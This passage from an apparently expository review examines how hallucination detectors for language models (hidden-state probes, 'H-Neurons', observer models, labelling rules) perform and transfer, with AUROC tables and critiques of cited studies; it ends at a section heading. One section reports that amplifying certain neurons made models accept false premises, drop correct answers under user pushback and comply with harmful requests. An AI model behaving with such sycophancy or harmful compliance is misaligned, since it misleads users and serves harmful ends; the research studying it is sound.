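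In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) changed the language as well as the dataset. They translated TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, into Arabic and used the 772 questions that kept their meaning. They also used HalluScore, a dataset written for Arabic. For six models, they measured how hidden states and attention change between layers, then trained a small neural network on these measurements and several summaries of the token probabilities. GPT-4o judged which answers were wrong. The table gives the AUROC on the Arabic version of TruthfulQA for each source of training data.

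| Model | Trained on Arabic TruthfulQA | Trained on English TruthfulQA | Trained on HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| SILMA | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Ministral | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Aya | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The result depends heavily on the model. A detector trained on English and applied to Arabic loses no performance for Phi-4-mini, but falls below chance for SILMA, a model optimised for Arabic. Alansari and colleagues suggest that multilingual models represent the two languages more similarly. Detectors trained on Arabic and applied to English had AUROCs from 0.44 to 0.66. These were lower than in the opposite direction for Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5 and Aya, and higher for the other three models.

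Internal measurements have different scales in English and Arabic, so Alansari and colleagues rescaled the data for each language separately. The rescaling uses no labels, but it requires a whole batch of answers in the new language. The detector was therefore not entirely fixed in advance, which makes these tests easier than they look.

The results on HalluScore itself are shaky because some models answered almost every question wrong. The F1 score for Phi-4-mini, which combines misses and false alarms, matches what a detector would get by flagging all 206 test answers if 197 of them were wrong. Only nine answers would then be correct, and the AUROC would depend on where those nine happened to rank.

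### Fewer than one neuron in a thousand

A probe on a full hidden state has thousands of weights and many chances to fit something irrelevant. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, claim that a far smaller set of numbers predicts hallucination and generalises well. They put TriviaQA questions to a model ten times each and kept only those it got right every time or wrong every time without refusing, until they had 1,000 of each. GPT-4o then marked the answer tokens. At each token, they measured how much neuron j contributed to the output of its feed-forward network:

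$$\text{CETT}_j = \frac{\lVert h^{(j)}\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Here $h^{(j)}$ is the vector that the neuron adds and $h$ is the network's whole output. If their lengths are 0.3 and 15, the contribution is 0.02.

Gao and colleagues averaged each neuron's contribution over the answer tokens and fitted a logistic regression to predict which answers were wrong. They included the other tokens of each response as negative examples, so that the regression would not select neurons that are active throughout a response. Training minimised the usual prediction loss plus an *L1 penalty*:

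$$\lambda\sum_j |\theta_j|$$

The penalty adds to the loss for every nonzero weight $\theta_j$, so training sets most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the *H-Neurons*. They make up less than 0.1% of all neurons, and in Llama-3.1-8B only 0.002%, or about nine neurons.

The next table gives the accuracy of these classifiers for three of the six models. The figures in brackets show the accuracy when using the same number of random neurons. Right and wrong responses were equally common, so guessing would give 50%.

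| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

Gao and colleagues write that H-Neurons beat random neurons in every setting, but Llama-3.1-8B's result on invented things contradicts this. The test on invented things also seems to measure something different from the other tests. When someone asks who makes a medicine that doesn't exist, the only faithful response is to decline or point out the problem, so the classifier presumably separates answering from declining. That could be easy to do from many parts of the network, which would explain why random neurons reach 80.9% for Mistral on this test.

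Random neurons are also a weak comparison for the other columns, because they weren't selected to predict anything. The 1,000 wrong answers in the training data came from different questions than the 1,000 right answers, and the questions answered wrongly were probably about more obscure things. A neuron that responds to obscure names would then get a positive weight even if it had no role in producing errors. Neurons selected to predict obscurity would have been a stronger comparison.

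To test what H-Neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), adopted a false statement from the prompt, gave up a correct answer when the user objected, or complied with a harmful request. All four generally became more common as the factor rose, though not steadily in every model. They conclude that the neurons encode *over-compliance*, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth, and that hallucination is one result of it.

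That conclusion goes beyond the experiment, which measured compliance, not how often the model gives confident wrong answers to ordinary factual questions. Of the behaviors measured, accepting a false premise is the most similar to giving such answers. But adopting a false statement from the prompt can even be the right response, for example when a model is asked where a document says the 2024 Olympics were held and the document names the wrong city.

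### Do the same neurons predict errors elsewhere?

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the selection in six domains with five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They computed each neuron's contribution slightly differently, without dividing by the whole output. The tasks were to answer trivia questions, identify the holding of a legal case, classify the sentiment of financial news, answer school science questions, judge whether an action is morally acceptable, and detect vulnerable code. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in the other five.

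Some classifiers scored far below chance when trained on one domain and tested on another. On moral judgements, a classifier trained on law had an AUROC of 0.26 in Phi-3.5-mini (192 test examples), and one trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 in Nemotron-Mini-4B (66 test examples). Vaddi and Vaddi infer that neurons that predict errors in one domain can predict correct answers in another, and that hallucination has no universal neural signature.

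The classifier may be detecting only which answer the model gave, which could explain at least some of these results. Imagine 100 functions, of which 30 are vulnerable, and a model that answers "yes" for all 30 and for 35 of the safe ones. All 35 errors are then "yes" answers, while 35 of the 65 correct answers are "no". A classifier that detects only whether the answer was "yes" has an AUROC of 0.77. On a second task where the model answers "no" too often, to the same degree, the same classifier has an AUROC of 0.23. The scores would differ this much even if the same process caused the errors in both tasks.

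Answer format could also explain the best transfer, which was between law and science, with average AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.72. These were the only two multiple-choice tasks of the six. Vaddi and Vaddi instead suggest that both rely on structured logical reasoning.

Some of these errors are also probably not hallucinations. If a model labels a sentence about a company's sales "neutral" and the annotators chose "positive", it has misclassified the sentence but hasn't invented anything. The label for a moral judgement records what annotators thought, so a model that disagrees with them may not be stating a falsehood. Calling safe code vulnerable is a false statement, but it looks more like faulty analysis than fabrication. The same doubt applies to the sentiment data in Orgad and colleagues' experiments. Poor transfer to such tasks shows that a score does not predict every kind of error, but it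 doesn't show that hallucinations have no common signal.

The signal still generalizes poorly when sentiment, morality and code are left out. Among trivia, law and science, the average AUROC is 0.82 within a domain and 0.615 between domains. Without the two pairings of law and science, the between-domain average falls to about 0.57. All the models are small, and Vaddi and Vaddi leave open whether larger ones have more general representations.

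They also tested whether H-Neurons affect the error rate. In three models, they set the activations of each domain's neurons to zero and asked 200 new questions per domain. The hallucination rate rose by 0.19 percentage points, a change not statistically distinguishable from zero. Tripling the activations lowered it by 0.06 points. Zeroing the neurons removes the classifier's input, so its score must have changed while the errors stayed about as common. This is strong evidence that these neurons were not producing the errors, but it doesn't exclude a process that runs through many other neurons with similar activity.

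### Are they the right neurons?

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues examined that possibility in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They repeated Gao and colleagues' neuron selection on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. In Gemma, the selected neurons, between four and nine of 348,160, again detected hallucinations, with an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on the biomedical dataset BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Refusals counted as wrong answers, so some of this success may come from detecting refusals.

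They then ran five checks on whether the selected neurons are special. The table lists them with the results for Gemma.

| Check | Result | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of each selected neuron with unselected ones | 19 of 22 have a partner with a correlation above 0.7 | More than about 30% have one |
| Overlap between selections from resampled training data | 0.45 to 0.69 | Below 0.7 |
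| Share of the neurons that a different penalty also ranks highest | 0 to 25% | Below 50% |
| Effect of suppression, compared with random neurons in the same layers | Accuracy of 0.472, against 0.482 for random neurons | No more effect than random neurons |
| Neurons shared between datasets | 4, 1 and 0 for the three pairs; none in all three | Overlap near zero |

The overlap in the second row is the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of ten neurons that share six have an index of 6/14, or 0.43. Vaddi and Vaddi found similar instability, with an average index of 0.47 when they repeated their selection with different random seeds.

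The L1 penalty explains much of this. Suppose two neurons always have the same activity, and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. It can put 1 on the first, 1 on the second or 0.5 on each, and the penalty is the same. Real neurons have only similar activity, and which one keeps its weight depends on small accidents in the data. A list of H-Neurons is therefore a sample from groups of similar neurons. The penalty in the third row, called L2, adds up squared weights. The penalty is 0.5 for an even split and 1 for putting all the weight on one neuron, so the classifier spreads its weight over the group.

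This also weakens any argument that different neurons imply different mechanisms. The neurons selected for BioASQ and NQ-Open do not overlap, yet the BioASQ classifier had an AUROC of 0.65 on NQ-Open, and the NQ-Open classifier had an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ. Over all six transfers between the three datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. The threshold transferred less well than the ranking. When the NQ-Open classifier was used for yes-or-no predictions on BioASQ, its balanced accuracy was only 0.54.

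### What suppression did to accuracy

If H-Neurons cause hallucinations, suppressing them should reduce a model's errors. In Gemma, suppressing them instead lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 0.496 to 0.472, or 12 fewer correct answers in 500. Cavus and colleagues treat this as confirmation of a causal effect because a paired significance test makes chance an unlikely explanation. The result does suggest that the neurons influence answers, but the effect is the opposite of what we would expect if the neurons caused errors. Doubling the activations also lowered accuracy, to 0.490. The simplest explanation is that the neurons take part in ordinary answering and that any disturbance to them slightly lowers accuracy.

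The over-compliance account could still be right, because the reported accuracy doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers. Suppose Gemma at first gives 248 correct answers and 252 confident wrong ones. With the neurons suppressed, it gives 236 correct answers, 200 wrong ones and 64 refusals. Accuracy falls from 0.496 to 0.472, as reported, but the model hallucinates about a fifth less. If it instead gives 236 correct answers and 264 wrong ones, accuracy is the same but hallucinations have increased. Researchers need to count refusals separately to tell these cases apart.

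The comparison with random neurons weakens the result further. Suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered Gemma's accuracy to 0.482, so more than half of the drop might have occurred whichever neurons were suppressed. In MedGemma on BioASQ, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy from 0.486 to 0.477, while suppressing random ones raised it to 0.504, a change twice as large. The significance test compares the model with the selected neurons suppressed to the normal model, not to the random controls. Cavus and colleagues also did not check whether suppression harms the model's general abilities.

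After these checks, H-Neurons still predict errors on similar factual questions, at least in most of the models tested. Gao and colleagues' evidence that the neurons affect compliance also stands, since neither later study repeated those tests. But no experiment has shown that suppressing these neurons reduces confident factual errors.

### Why a probe might fail to transfer

One explanation for failed transfer, which Vaddi and Vaddi favour, is that hallucinations come from different processes in different domains. It would also apply if datasets contain different mixtures of associated and unassociated hallucinations. A probe that detects guessing would work on datasets where most errors are guesses, and fail where most come from strong but false associations.

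Hallucinations may also share a signal even though the probe learned something else. Nothing in training favors a general signal over a shortcut that separates the training examples equally well, such as the JSON in RAGTruth's prompts. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) raises this possibility about probes trained on a single dataset. It proposes training one linear probe on many diverse datasets, where a shortcut from any one of them is less useful, and testing it on tasks outside the training data.

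Datasets may also differ in what their labels mean. RAGTruth labels record whether the supplied material supports a response, while TriviaQA labels record whether an answer is true. Suppose a document wrongly says the 2024 Olympics were held in Cape Town, and a model answers "Paris" on one attempt and "Cape Town" on another. A perfect detector of false statements would flag "Cape Town". Under RAGTruth's standard the hallucination is "Paris", so the detector would rank the two answers backwards despite working as designed.

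An experiment to tell these explanations apart could use one model and short questions in a single format, covering six factual subjects. Some questions should come with a document that contains false statements, so that an answer can be supported by the document but still be false. Within each subject, the researchers would match right and wrong answers by how well known the people or things they mention are, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting obscurity. They would then label the same answers in two ways. One set of labels would follow the varied rules of existing datasets, with answers judged by support in some subjects and by truth in others, and refusals sometimes counted as errors. The other set would count only confident false statements as hallucinations in every subject and leave out refusals. If probes transfer much better between subjects with the uniform labels, the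 earlier failures came largely from the labels, because the model's answers and hidden states are the same in both cases.

If the probes still transfer poorly, the next step is to train a probe on five subjects and test it on the sixth, without increasing the total number of training examples. Suppose probes score 0.82 on their own subject and 0.60 on a new one. If training on five subjects raises the score on the new subject to about 0.80, the subjects share a signal that the narrower probes missed. If it stays near 0.60, separate mechanisms become more likely, although the subjects could still share a signal that a linear probe can't detect.

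A shared signal could still be a by-product of several processes, so the last step has to be an intervention. The researchers would shift the model's hidden states along the direction that predicts errors in one subject, then count confident errors and refusals in all six subjects. If the medicine direction changes errors about medicine but not geography, and the geography direction does the reverse, the two subjects have at least partly separate mechanisms. If either direction changes errors in both, the subjects probably share part of a mechanism, provided that random shifts of the same size don't have the same effect. If no direction changes the number of errors in any subject, the directions are only correlates of error, and the number of mechanisms remains unknown.

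## Does the signal lie in the model's computation or in the text?

A model with fixed weights always computes the same hidden states for the same text, so whatever a probe finds in them is a fact about the text as that model processes it, and may have little to do with the model itself. Suppose a model's wrong answers average 30 words and its right ones 12. Hidden states carry information about length, so a probe trained on correctness labels could do well by measuring length alone. Counting the words, or probing any other model that read the same answers, would then work about as well.

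Topic, wording and rarity offer similar shortcuts, as the task rule on RAGTruth and the Wikipedia page views in Cheang and colleagues' comparison showed.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) divides the information in a hidden state into a question side, which different models can share, such as the question's subject and type, and a model side, which is specific to one model. If one model learned a birthday in training and another didn't, their hidden states may differ in a way that nobody could predict from the question. A detector has to use the model side to reveal anything specific to that model's computation.

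### Control tasks and text-only baselines

A probe can get a good score by memorising its training data. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. The labels contain no linguistic information, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

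A researcher could adapt this to hallucination by taking questions about 500 people and using one coin toss per person to label all the questions about that person. Suppose a probe predicts 85% of the correctness labels on new questions about the same people, and 80% of the coin-toss labels. Most of its accuracy could come from memorizing names. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies, here 5 percentage points, the probe's *selectivity*.

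Probes on full hidden states can memorise much of their training data. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained a probe on 15,090 responses, each represented by a hidden state of 5,120 numbers from Qwen2.5 14B. The probe separated its training examples almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9995, but scored only 0.80 on new ones. Compressing each state to 512 numbers before training raised the test score to 0.89 and nearly closed the gap between training and test scores.

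A control task can't expose a shortcut such as length, because a probe that measured only length would fail to predict the coin tosses and so would have high selectivity. To check for such a shortcut, researchers need a baseline that uses only that feature. On RAGTruth, ranking responses by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.66. Rathmayr and colleagues then sorted the responses into ten length bands and compared only responses in the same band. Their best probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its success.

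In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's hidden states to predict, before the model answers, whether its answer will be right. As a baseline that uses only the question, they trained probes on the states of an embedding model, a network that turns texts into vectors. The baseline predicted errors just as well on maths problems and slightly less well on factual questions. Reducing factual questions to their names and nouns also preserved much of the probes' accuracy, which suggests that a substantial part of that accuracy comes from how familiar those names and concepts are.

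### A text baseline that uses the answer key

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argue that benchmark construction explains much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. They tested 22 methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the methods on 11 other models. Their text baseline turns each answer into a list of word weights, in which rarer words count for more, and measures the cosine similarity between two lists:

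$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hallucinated}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{reference}})\big)$$

The table gives AUROCs for this baseline and five detectors with Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT here refers to Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, not Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector. The probe uses differences between hidden states at four upper layers.

| Dataset | Text baseline | SAPLMA | DRIFT | Semantic entropy probe | EigenScore | HaloScope |
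|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Legal | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| RAGTruth | not given | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

On HaluEval, the text baseline reaches an AUROC of 0.98 without access to the model. Hussain and Kantarcioglu infer that a detector with a similar AUROC is picking up differences in wording. But two scores can have the same AUROC and still rank the answers differently. A better test would compare only answers with similar text scores, as Rathmayr and colleagues did with answers of similar length.

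The baseline also needs the reference answer, and comparing a response with that answer is enough to mark it right or wrong. A high score therefore doesn't show that wrong answers are generally worded differently from right ones. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on the words of the responses, with the same labels as the probes but without the reference answers.

The formula is unclear. Its inputs are the hallucinated answer and the reference answer, so it gives both answers to a question the same score. On TruthfulQA, which contributes 817 pairs of answers, that would make the AUROC 0.5 instead of 0.69. Presumably the actual calculation compares the response being judged with the reference.

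Part of the problem may come from Hussain and Kantarcioglu's prompts. For the first four datasets in the table, they put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt, and their diagram of the format shows them labelled "Correct" and "Hallucination". A probe then only has to detect which one the response repeats. They attribute this format to the datasets, but researchers don't have to use it. Alansari and colleagues, for example, had models generate their own answers to TruthfulQA's questions.

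When Hussain and Kantarcioglu let Llama answer HaluEval's questions freely, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The answer format evidently matters a lot, but this result can't show how many earlier studies used the original format.

The paper classes both RAGTruth and HaluBench as freely generated, but their results are very different. On RAGTruth, most methods scored close to chance. The paper gives the range as 0.43 to 0.57, although its full results also include a 0.39 and a 0.78. On HaluBench, SAPLMA and DRIFT both averaged 0.88 across the 12 models, while most methods that don't use correctness labels scored between 0.50 and 0.68 with Llama-3.3-70B. The paper also puts the text baseline near 0.50 on freely generated answers, but its table lists 0.77 for HaluBench.

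Some of the scores near chance may result from the temperature setting. Semantic entropy and EigenScore measure how much repeated answers differ. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report using a temperature of 0 for every generation pass, so the model always picks the most probable token. If this included the repeated answers, all ten would be identical and these methods would have no differences to measure. That would fit EigenScore's 0.50 on four of the six datasets, though not its 0.59 on TruthfulQA.

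### Reading another model's text

Using two models separates the text from the computation behind it more directly. One model, the *generator*, writes the text, and a different model, the *observer*, only reads it. If a probe on the observer's hidden states detects the generator's hallucinations, the text and whatever the observer has learned must together provide enough information to detect them.

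Rathmayr and colleagues did this with RAGTruth, whose responses come from six generators, including GPT-4. They gave an observer model the source documents, the question and the finished response as plain text. They then averaged the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the response tokens, compressed the result, and trained a logistic regression to predict whether human annotators had marked any part of the response as unsupported.

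On 2,700 test responses, the AUROC ranged from 0.879 with Qwen2.5 3B as the observer to 0.894 with Qwen2.5 14B. Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that leaving a generator out of the training data lowers the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

This result counts against the idea that detection needs a signal private to the generator. The observer receives only the text, so its probe would have scored near chance if the detectable signal existed only in the generator's hidden states. A probe on the generator's own states therefore shows a private signal only if it scores better than an observer's probe on the same text.

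The argument has less force when the source text is in the prompt. Any competent reader with both the document and the response can spot a mismatch, such as "Paris" where the document names Cape Town, without knowing anything about the generator. If the question is about someone's birthday and there is no document, the observer can check the answer only against its own memory. An observer's success on RAGTruth therefore doesn't show whether it would do as well on questions that a model answers from memory.

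The result also doesn't show that the generator has no private signal. Rathmayr and colleagues say they did not test a probe on a generator's own hidden states under the same protocol, so they can't measure what is lost by using an observer. That comparison is possible for the four generators with open weights, but not for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, whose weights are closed.

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer directly whether any part of the response was unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The AUROCs were between 0.418 and 0.728, far below those of the probes on the same models. They conclude that the hidden states contain information that the model's stated answer doesn't reflect.

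However, the probes had learned from 15,090 labelled responses, while the models answered the question without any examples. Of two other systems that classify the text, MiniCheck, an existing fact-checking model that Rathmayr and colleagues did not train further, scored 0.663, while LettuceDetect-large, which was trained on RAGTruth's annotations, scored 0.864. Much of the probes' advantage could therefore come from learning what the annotators counted as unsupported. Rathmayr and colleagues also used a single untuned prompt, and they treat the scores from direct questions as lower bounds.

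*External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) compares a generator's own states with an observer's on a small scale, using a detector that tries to find the exact token where a hallucination begins. The generator was Mistral 7B, answering RAGTruth questions, and the observer was SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters. Only 57 of the 11,914 test tokens began a hallucination, so the paper uses the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on the share of flagged tokens that are real errors. Random scores would give an area of about 0.005.

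| Classifier on the hidden states | Mistral's own states | SmolLM2's states |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with rules for valid sequences | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same, with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with rules for valid sequences | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The smaller observer does better than Mistral with three of the five classifiers, and its best score is slightly higher, so greater size can't explain its advantage. But with 57 cases and a single training run, a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance, as Gupta and Buscaldi acknowledge. Their choice of layers may also have lowered Mistral's scores. When they predicted SmolLM2's own hallucinations, a random set of its layers did at least as well on most measures as the layers they had selected. The documents were again part of the task, so this comparison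 has the same limit as the larger study.

### The conflict over RAGTruth

Rathmayr and colleagues' probes scored at least 0.879 on the dataset where PARALLAX found almost nothing above chance. The obvious difference is the amount of training data. In PARALLAX, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 responses and held out a fifth for testing, leaving 400 for training. DRIFT has 49,164 inputs for Llama-3.3-70B, so it could easily fit chance patterns in so few examples.

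Rathmayr and colleagues also compared probe designs. In cross-validation on 5,000 responses, probes that averaged over all response tokens scored 0.73 to 0.80, while probes on the second-to-last token scored 0.63 to 0.70. PARALLAX's version of SAPLMA also uses a single token near the end. With all 15,090 responses, leaving out the compression step lowered scores by 0.03 to 0.10 at the default settings. These losses overlap, so we can't add them up, but together with a small training set they could plausibly bring a single-token probe down to about 0.6.

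The test set was also small. If it contained 100 responses, about 31 of them hallucinated, a detector no better than chance would usually score an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62. Chance could therefore explain most of the spread in PARALLAX's results, but not the gap between the studies, because a detector with a true AUROC of 0.88 would hardly ever score below 0.75 on such a test. A shortage of training data doesn't fully explain the gap either. On HaluBench, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's best methods reached 0.91 or more with the same number of training examples, and did almost as well with as few as 20.

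The remaining difference could come from a mismatch between labels and text. RAGTruth's annotators labelled responses by six models from 2023, not including Llama-3.3-70B, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe as responding freely. If Llama wrote new responses but Hussain and Kantarcioglu kept the old labels, those labels describe other models' text. Even a perfect detector would then score little above 0.5, unless the same prompts tend to cause hallucinations in every model.

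If Llama instead read the stored responses, it was an observer, like the models in Rathmayr and colleagues' study. In that case, PARALLAX didn't test a generator's own hidden states on RAGTruth.

Some of the 0.894 AUROC comes from differences between tasks, since their hallucination rates in the test set range from 18% to 64%. Averaging the AUROCs for the three tasks gives 0.859, which is still far above chance. A probe can therefore detect unsupported responses on RAGTruth when it has enough training data and the labels were made for the text it reads. Training PARALLAX's probes on the stored responses, first with 400 examples and then with 15,090, would show how much of the conflict is due to the amount of training data.

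### Observers without a source document

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had five models write long answers to factual prompts from memory. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and marked names, dates, citations and similar details as supported or not. The researchers trained a detector on each model, using that model's own answers, and then ran that model and its detector on the other four models' answers.

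The detectors' AUROCs on other models' text were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on a model's own text. Obeso and colleagues suggest that their detectors mostly capture features of factuality that don't depend on the model. This is stronger evidence against a large private signal than the RAGTruth results, because the detectors had no document to compare the text with.

These detectors also include *LoRA adapters*, small trainable additions to the model's weights, so training can change the hidden states to make errors easier to detect, whereas a probe alone leaves them unchanged. For Llama-3.3-70B run on its own answers, the adapters raised the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.90. The experiment shows what a model can learn to detect in another model's text, which may be more than a linear probe could detect from its original hidden states.

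An observer could succeed at this task by knowing the correct fact, or by responding to names that are rare in its own training data and probably in the generator's too. Larger models made better observers, which fits the first explanation, although they also had larger adapters. The second explanation is also possible because Obeso and colleagues counted a detail as hallucinated if Claude found insufficient information about it. A real but obscure citation could therefore be labelled a hallucination, and a detector that responded only to obscurity would be scored as correct for flagging it. A person who checked 50 of Claude's labels agreed with 84% of them.

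### Does a model's own state predict its errors best?

If a model has private information about its errors, it should predict them better than another model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Given only the question, the fine-tuned Llama predicted correctly 77.6% of the time and the fine-tuned Qwen 78.2%, so Llama had no advantage in predicting its own success.

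But these accuracies are weak evidence. Llama3-70B answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would do about as well. Equal scores at that level could mean neither model had learned much. When the predictors were also given the response, Qwen predicted both models' errors better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen being able to answer more of the questions correctly.

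Another of their results gives better evidence that much of what predicts errors is common to many models. They trained one Qwen3-8B model on the records of eight models' right and wrong answers, and compared it with eight predictors, each trained on a single model's record. The combined predictor was better for every model, by an average of 0.041 AUROC. These are fine-tuned predictors that answer "yes" or "no", so the experiments don't directly test what a probe could find in a model's hidden states.

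Ashuach and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B the same questions, drawn from three factual datasets and two sets of maths problems. They trained probes on the hidden states at the last token of each question to predict each model's errors, once from its own states and once from another model's.

On the full test sets, a model's own states did not consistently predict its errors better than other models' states did. Gemma's states were slightly better at predicting Gemma's errors on factual questions, but they were usually also the best external predictor of the other models' errors. There may be no private signal, or agreement between the models may hide it. On about 80% of the factual questions, two models were either both right or both wrong, so a signal in Gemma's states that Gemma will answer correctly would usually predict Llama's success too.

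To remove this overlap, they scored the same trained probes only on questions where one of the two models was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states predicted its errors better than another model's did, for all three models and all three datasets. On maths problems, a model's own states still had no advantage.

Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%, which seems to be a share of the gap between the external probe's score and a perfect score. In a version of the test that added a fourth, larger model, the advantage averaged over layers was only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the reported figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 for probes on its own states, which is barely better than chance, and 0.50 for probes on the best external states. Choosing the best layer for each probe raised the advantage to as much as 0.08.

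Using only questions where the models disagreed also puts the external probe at a disadvantage. If Gemma knows an answer and Llama doesn't, a sign of knowledge in Gemma's states leads the external probe to predict that Llama will be right, and on these questions that prediction is always wrong. The same sign was useful on the 80% of questions where the models agreed. Part of the advantage of using a model's own states may therefore come from this penalty, so we can't infer from the size of the advantage how much better those states would be on ordinary questions. The advantage still suggests that the states contain something specific to each model, since information common to both would not favour either probe.

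The advantage was near zero in the early layers and became reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15. Ashuach and colleagues link this to the retrieval of stored facts, which differ from model to model. Success in maths may depend more on the structure of the problem, which any model can get from the question. All these probes used only the question, so the private signal can indicate at most whether the model is likely to answer correctly.

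## What do labels, validation sets and calibration add to a detector's score?

An AUROC compares a detector's scores with labels, so changing the labels changes the AUROC even when the detector stays the same. Researchers also use labelled data to choose a detector's layer and settings, and to turn its scores into probabilities. Some of a detector's apparent success can therefore come from that data rather than from anything inside the model.

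### How researchers mark answers

Few researchers can check thousands of answers by hand, so most use an automatic rule. The simplest is string matching, which marks an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. If the reference is "Jon Fosse", this rule accepts the wrong answer "It was Haruki Murakami, not Jon Fosse" and rejects the correct answer "Fosse".

An overlap score gives credit for partial matches. A popular one, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between. If this sequence has k words, the response has m and the reference has n, the score is

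$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2k}{m+n}$$

Researchers often count a response as correct if it scores at least 0.3 against a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Jon Fosse" and the model's response is "The Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023 was awarded to the Norwegian writer Jon Fosse". This 15-word response shares two words with the reference, so it scores 0.24 and counts as a hallucination. With a two-word reference, no response of more than 11 words can pass. But the wrong date "4 May 1939" scores 0.67 against "4 May 1929" and counts as correct.

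A *model judge* is a second language model that takes the question, the reference answer and the response, and labels the response as correct or incorrect. It can accept a correct response that is worded differently from the reference answer, but it also makes errors of its own.

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) compared ROUGE-L and a GPT-4o-mini judge with human annotators. Three annotators labeled 200 of Mistral 7B's answers to NQ-Open questions. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is agreement by chance, 1 is perfect). The annotators found only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as hallucinated to be wrong, compared with 74% of those that the judge marked. Both methods caught 96% of the wrong answers.

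Both methods look worse in these figures than they would on a random sample, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately included answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. The judge agreed with 63% of ROUGE-L's hallucination labels over Mistral's answers to three datasets.

They then scored several detectors twice, once with each set of labels. The table gives average AUROCs over the three datasets.

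| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L labels | Llama 3.1 8B, judge labels | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral 7B, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

The labels determine which detector looks best. EigenScore leads for both models with ROUGE-L labels, and semantic entropy leads for both with judge labels. The largest fall on a single dataset after switching from ROUGE-L to judge labels was for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9% drop because they divide by the lower figure, but it is 31% of the starting value. Some scores rose slightly with the judge's labels, so ROUGE-L doesn't inflate every detector's score.

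The form of the answers also affects the gap between the two AUROCs. For EigenScore on Llama, the gap shrank from 0.077 to 0.014 when the prompt included five example answers, probably because the model's answers became more like the reference answers.

### How label errors change AUROC

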